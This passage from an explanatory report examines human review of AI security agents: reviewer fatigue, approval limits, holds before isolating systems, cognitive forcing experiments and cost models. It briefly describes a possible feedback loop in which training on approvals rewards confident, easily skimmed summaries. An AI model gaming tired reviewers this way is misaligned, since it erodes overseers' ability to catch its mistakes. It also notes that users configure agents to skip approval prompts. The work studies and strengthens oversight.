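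Their evidence for the other two measures also comes from other fields. They support shifts by citing American limits on pilots' hours, and rotation by citing research on people who monitor automated systems and unmanned vehicles.

Rotation could help even a reviewer who isn't tired. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between doing a task with AI and doing it without. An analyst who regularly investigates alerts unaided would keep the skills she needs to notice when an agent's explanation is wrong. She would also work more slowly without AI, so the queue of alerts could grow.

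The paper also proposes breaks based on performance. An employer would plant known errors in an agent's output and make a reviewer rest, change tasks or retrain after missing one. Judging by Anthropic's figures, a single miss would probably be a poor trigger. If fresh reviewers miss 83 percent of dangerous commands and tired ones miss 95 percent, a tired reviewer is only about 1.14 times as likely to miss one. This rule would send most reviewers on a break, whether fresh or tired. To tell the two apart, a team would need many planted errors, or a task on which fresh reviewers usually succeed.

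Poor approvals could also affect later versions of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat each approval as a sign of success and train on it, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but haven't measured it.

### Limits by clock, count or estimated load

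A limit on session length can miss a burst of requests that a limit on the number of decisions would catch. Neither accounts for the difference between reviewing 25 simple file searches and reviewing 25 server shutdowns.

An adaptive limit would try to account for such differences. Conklin and colleagues proposed adjusting a submarine technician's alerts to her workload, which they would estimate from the state of the vessel rather than from how she handles the software. For instance, an open torpedo tube would count as high load and a training exercise as low.

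They also estimate exposure, which is how likely the current outside connections are to lead to a real cyberattack. A routine communications window brings high exposure but little extra work, so the software would show the technician more alerts. When the crew is evading a torpedo and there is no outside connection, the software would hold back less important alerts. If load and exposure are both high, whether it shows an alert would depend on how serious the alert is and whether the technician can reach experts ashore.

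As the technician's estimated capacity falls, the software would give her less to check for each alert. It could have her check all of the AI's reasoning, check only its riskiest step, or leave the alert to the AI and keep a record. This spares her attention when she is busiest but leaves more of the AI's mistakes unchecked. Conklin and colleagues require later audits, but these might find a mistake only after an attacker had used it.

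The estimate covers the whole control room, so it would be the same for a technician who had slept well and one who hadn't slept at all. A SOC could build a similar estimate from the number of open incidents and the staff on duty, but it would have the same weakness. Conklin and colleagues also haven't calibrated their rules yet.

| Limit | What it responds to | What it can miss | Data it needs |
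|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Time on task | A sudden burst of requests | Start and finish times |
| Decision count | Repeated approvals | A few long, difficult decisions | Number of decisions |
| Estimated load | Competing demands | Lost sleep, if the estimate uses only surroundings | Data on the workplace, or on the reviewer herself |

A limit on the number of approvals between breaks seems the best fit for repetitive approvals, because repetition is the suspected cause of the problem. But a company could get around it by bundling ten commands into one request, which would reduce the count without reducing what the analyst has to read. A time limit is a better fit for long periods of watching in which the analyst decides very little. A team could use both and require a break when the analyst reaches either limit, but no trial has yet shown which thresholds would reduce mistakes.

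### Measuring tiredness

A more individual estimate would need data from the reviewer's body or behaviour. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory research that combined physiological measures to estimate mental load with better than 90 percent accuracy, but they reject physiological sensors for use on a submarine as too intrusive and fragile.

A sensor that detects overload with 90 percent accuracy could still trigger many unnecessary breaks. If an analyst is overloaded in 10 of every 100 ten-minute periods, and the sensor classifies 90 percent of both overloaded and normal periods correctly, it would flag nine of the 10 overloaded periods and nine of the 90 normal ones. Half of its warnings would be wrong. Accuracy could be lower in a real workplace, where coffee, stress or climbing stairs can also change a person's heart rate.

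Review times are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's actions become more complicated. Either pattern could come from fading attention or from growing skill.

They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who knew about the measure could also defeat it by leaving each request open for a few extra seconds. Conklin and colleagues add that a load estimate could be unfair to people whose normal capacity differs from the assumed level.

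An employer could reduce the intrusion by pooling results across a team and keeping them out of performance reviews. Pooled data could still show whether approvals become less accurate after a certain number of requests, which the team needs to know to set a common limit, but it couldn't show when a particular analyst needs to stop.

Companies can reduce unnecessary approval requests without monitoring the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises companies to adjust the sandbox first if too many mundane actions need review, for example by letting the agent write to a specific scratch folder. Such a narrow permission removes repetitive prompts without letting the agent run arbitrary commands. The SOC equivalent would be to let an agent search more logs without asking, while an analyst still approves every step that cuts off a device or locks an account.

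## Waiting before acting on a critical alert

Before software cuts off a device, a team may want more than a quick approval from an analyst at the end of a long shift. A delayed review adds a check but can also give an attacker more time.

### A hold, a second look and an independent review

Suppose that at 3 a.m. an AI assistant labels a large transfer from a file server as data theft and proposes isolating the server. The analyst approves, but she may have made a mistake. She may have clicked on the wrong server. She may have been too tired to check the backup schedule, which would have shown that the transfer was routine. Or she may have checked an old schedule because nobody had told her the company had changed backup providers.

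A short hold begins after she has answered, unlike OWASP's decision timeouts. The software waits perhaps two minutes before it isolates the server, and she can cancel during that time. The hold can help her catch a wrong click if the screen shows the server's name and she looks at it. New evidence may also arrive, such as a message from the server's owner. But she is just as tired two minutes later, so she probably won't reconsider the transfer itself.

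If she looks again after a break or the next morning, she may think to check the schedule. But she would still check the old one, and she may remember her first verdict and look for reasons to keep it.

A rested colleague could catch all three mistakes, especially if he knows about the new provider. But he has to be available at 3 a.m., and he should judge the alert before he learns what she decided. Even then, both may make the same mistake if they rely on an AI summary that leaves out where the data went.

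A second opinion helps less the more often both reviewers make mistakes on the same alerts. If each would wrongly isolate 20 percent of harmless systems and their mistakes are unrelated, they would agree on isolating only 4 percent of those systems. If the second reviewer always repeats the first one's mistakes, the rate stays at 20 percent. When the same person takes a second look, the rate is probably somewhere in between.

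Requiring two people to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each recognises 90 percent of real attacks, they will both recognise only 81 percent, again assuming their mistakes are unrelated. The team therefore needs a rule for disagreements, such as isolating the system until a third person has looked.

### Making people wait for the AI's advice

Most experiments on imposed delay hold back the AI's advice, not the person's decision. The best known, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think at the moment they decide.

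The study's 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, which was correct for 75 percent of the meals. Each person tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

Some people worked without AI. Others saw its advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people waited 30 seconds for the advice, decided before seeing it and could then change their answer, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows the results for identifying the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

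| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

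Accuracy across all the questions hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the averages imply that when its advice was correct, people were right about 72 percent of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67 percent of the time with the forcing designs. The designs seem to have made people more doubtful of good advice as well as bad.

The experiment provides little evidence for waiting in particular. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, and the fall from 64 to 48 percent is an average across all three. The study took about 15 minutes, so it tested automation bias in people who had only just started work and can't show whether a delay helps someone who has been reviewing for seven hours.

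Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed advice at once (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, though those differences could be due to chance. People who coped best with wrong advice tended to like and trust the system least. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 77 to 57 percent with the forcing designs, but this group clearly preferred the designs that showed advice at once. Among the others, the share fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not statistically significant.

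Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes one commentator, Riva, who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to put up with more friction than consumers do. Analysts may therefore be more willing to tolerate a hold. But many programmers have written rules that let Claude Code run commands without asking, and an analyst who finds a hold pointless may look for a similar way around it.

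### Newer tests of delay and friction

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) also reports a loss of good advice, in three preregistered experiments. People judged whether two photographs showed the same man. In some conditions they saw the AI's answer along with the photographs. In others they had to ask for it, or saw it only after making a decision that contradicted it.

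None of the delayed versions significantly changed overall accuracy. People were less likely to follow the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, when they had already made a decision that contradicted it. That is a poor tradeoff when the AI is usually right, as this one was 92.5 percent of the time. In 1,000 pairs, it would give 75 wrong answers and 925 right ones. A delay that led people to reject another 20 percent of the wrong answers would prevent 15 errors, but rejecting just 2 percent more of the right ones would add about 18.

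A SOC might still accept that trade-off for alerts the AI recommends dismissing, because a missed attack is usually far worse than an unnecessary investigation.

Delay can also make an AI's answer look better than it is. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used the same chatbot with a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. The length of the wait didn't affect how people used the chatbot. But people who waited two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful, and many participants thought the longer waits meant the AI was deliberating. Buçinca's 30-second wait came with the message "AI is processing the image", which could have given the same impression. A SOC that imposes a hold should therefore label it as time for the analyst to check, so that analysts don't think the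 AI is using it for extra analysis.

This effect may depend on the setting. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that when users watched an answer being written, a longer wait did not make them detectably more likely to vote for it. Long waits also made users less likely to keep asking questions. That could be a serious drawback in security work, where an analyst may discover an invented detail only by asking the assistant where it came from.

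What people do during a pause may matter more than its length. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts to review. Participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, questions about what would happen if a step changed, both sets, or neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load, but answering both sets may not have helped and may even have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so asking analysts which prompts they prefer is a poor way to choose between them. During the hold on the file server, an analyst might usefully ask what the AI is assuming about where backups go.

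Requiring extra effort from people doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 150 people, a chatbot tried to steer users into poor choices as they planned a trip and a work presentation. People followed its suggestions 71.7 percent of the time without protection and 53.7 percent when a warning appeared beside the message. The warning had no detectable benefit over no protection when people also had to write a reply to it. Writing may have taken attention away from the message, but the researchers didn't measure attention. With 30 people in each group, they could also have missed a modest benefit. They cite another 2026 study, by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing failed to counteract biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

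In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with a diagnostic AI, adding a confirmation step increased acceptance of the AI's advice. Real analysts may behave differently, but software that makes disagreeing slower than agreeing risks pushing them towards the AI's recommendation. A hold should therefore apply to every isolation, whether or not the AI recommended it.

A visible countdown could also do harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe, though not more frequent, since people moved closer to the AI's wrong answers. This finding is tentative because the study recorded few cases of the bias. If it is right, a hold that gives the analyst two minutes to object before the system acts may create the time pressure it is meant to relieve.

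### How fast attackers spread

A 30-second delay rarely matters in a diet quiz, but during a network intrusion the attacker may be moving in that time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another system. In criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike describes this as a 65 percent increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

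Breakout time is measured from when the attacker gets in, so part of it has already passed when the analyst opens the alert. Suppose the alert appears after five minutes, waits eight minutes in the queue and takes six minutes to investigate. An analyst who acts at once isolates the machine at minute 19, ten minutes before an average breakout. A ten-minute hold would use up that margin. Some attackers move much faster than average, and manual review would not have stopped the 27-second breakout even without a hold.

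Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports a still shorter time for hand-offs between criminal groups. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks, then pass their access to another group, which may install ransomware. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median time from first access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection.

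The 22 seconds measure how quickly attackers hand off access, while CrowdStrike's 29 minutes measure how fast an attacker spreads, so the two figures are not comparable. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The 22-second figure still shows that a team can no longer assume it has hours between a minor infection and a serious attack. Mandiant and CrowdStrike both sell protection against intrusions, and their figures come from the cases they happened to see.

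### What ten minutes costs

Whether to wait depends on how often critical alerts are real and how much each mistake costs. At a hypothetical company, a ten-minute wait adds $20,000 of damage if the alert is real, and wrongly isolating a system costs $50,000. Without a second look, the analyst isolates every system under attack and 20 percent of those with false alerts. A second look during the wait cuts that share to 10 percent.

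If p is the share of critical alerts that are real, the average net saving per alert is

(1 − p) × (0.20 − 0.10) × $50,000 − p × $20,000

When 30 percent of alerts are real, the second look saves $3,500 per alert by preventing wrong isolations, but waiting costs $6,000, so the company loses $2,500. When 10 percent are real, the second look saves $4,500 and waiting costs $2,000, so the company gains $2,500. The company breaks even when 20 percent of alerts are real.

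A manager may find it easier to count what share of the analyst's proposed isolations turn out to be justified. At the balance point, out of 100 alerts, she would propose isolation for all 20 real ones and 16 of the 80 false ones, so 20 of her 36 proposals, or about 56 percent, would be justified. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the share is below that. A good analyst with a reliable AI could easily exceed it, and the hold would then do more harm than good.

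The result depends heavily on the assumption that the second look halves wrong isolations, which nobody has measured in a SOC. The example also assumes that the second look never leads the analyst to reject a correct isolation, though Kokje's participants rejected good advice more often when it came late. If 10 percent of alerts are real, a missed attack costs an extra $500,000, and the second look causes the analyst to dismiss 5 percent of real attacks, those mistakes would cost an average of $2,500 per alert and cancel the entire gain.

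If damage grew steadily with time, a two-minute hold on a real alert would cost $4,000 instead of $20,000. But damage may increase suddenly, for instance when the attacker reaches a second machine. Two minutes may also be too short for a useful second look.

### Isolating first and reviewing afterwards

The company can avoid most of this dilemma if it can undo the isolation. The analyst isolates the system immediately and the second look happens while it is offline. If the alert proves false, she or her colleague reconnects it. Suppose ten minutes offline costs $2,000 and the other assumptions stay the same.

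| Average cost per critical alert | 30% of alerts real | 10% of alerts real |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once, no second look | $7,000 | $9,000 |
| Wait ten minutes for a second look, then isolate | $9,500 | $6,500 |
| Isolate at once, then take the second look | $3,640 | $4,680 |

Isolating first is the cheapest option in both cases. With 10 percent of alerts real, the $4,680 is $4,500 for the wrong isolations that the second look misses and $180 for those it reverses. Waiting adds no cost because the attacker can't use the isolated system to spread during the second look.

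The advantage of isolating first depends on how much a short interruption costs and how many alerts are real. If 10 percent are real, waiting becomes the better choice once ten minutes offline costs more than about $22,000, as it might for a payment system or a hospital server. If 30 percent are real, isolating first is cheaper even when a brief interruption costs the full $50,000.

How long to wait depends partly on whether the action can be reversed. An analyst can reconnect a laptop or unlock an account in moments, although the interruption may already have made a file transfer or a customer's order fail. Wiping a disk is permanent, and restarting a machine can destroy evidence in its memory. In these cases, the team could isolate the system first, then wait longer before taking the step it can't undo.

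Once the system is isolated, the team has more time to find a rested reviewer, but the interruption does more harm the longer it lasts. Someone has to be responsible for completing the review by a set deadline. Otherwise, a system temporarily isolated at 3 a.m. may still be isolated when the staff arrive at nine.

When attackers spread within seconds, only software that acts before a person reviews the alert can isolate the system in time. This would protect more systems but also interrupt more healthy ones. If 90 of 100 critical alerts are false, an analyst who isolates systems for 20 percent of the false alerts interrupts 18 healthy systems. Software that isolates a system after every critical alert interrupts all 90.

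### Waiting to dismiss an alert

Pausing before responding to a suspected attack delays the response, but pausing before closing an alert that the analyst believes is harmless does not, because she was not planning to respond. A second look before closing the alert takes reviewers' time, but it can lead to an earlier response if the alert turns out to be real, and it helps an attacker no more than immediate dismissal would.

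Suppose that the analyst in the invented company sees 100 critical alerts, ten of them real, and now dismisses 73, including one of the real ones. A colleague who spends five minutes rechecking each dismissal needs about six hours. If he recognises half of the attacks that she misses, the company has an even chance of catching this one. At $500,000 for a missed attack, the recheck saves an expected $250,000, far more than six hours of his time costs. For the thousands of low-level alerts in a typical queue, the team would have time to recheck only a sample.

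Such a review can be useful even the next morning. Mandiant reports that intruders in its 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean operatives in corporate IT jobs. A check after 12 hours would be too late to stop a 29-minute breakout, but it could still shorten a two-week intrusion considerably. Mandiant also warns that "minor" alerts can very quickly become major compromises, so the colleague should start with the alerts that would indicate the most damaging attacks if they were real. Until the review, the software can keep dismissed alerts open and return one to the queue if the same machine triggers another.

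Rechecking dismissals could also help if analysts miss more threats late in a session, as the airport screeners did. A hold on isolations doesn't catch those mistakes. The incoming shift could start by reviewing the alerts dismissed in the last two hours, with the earlier verdicts hidden.
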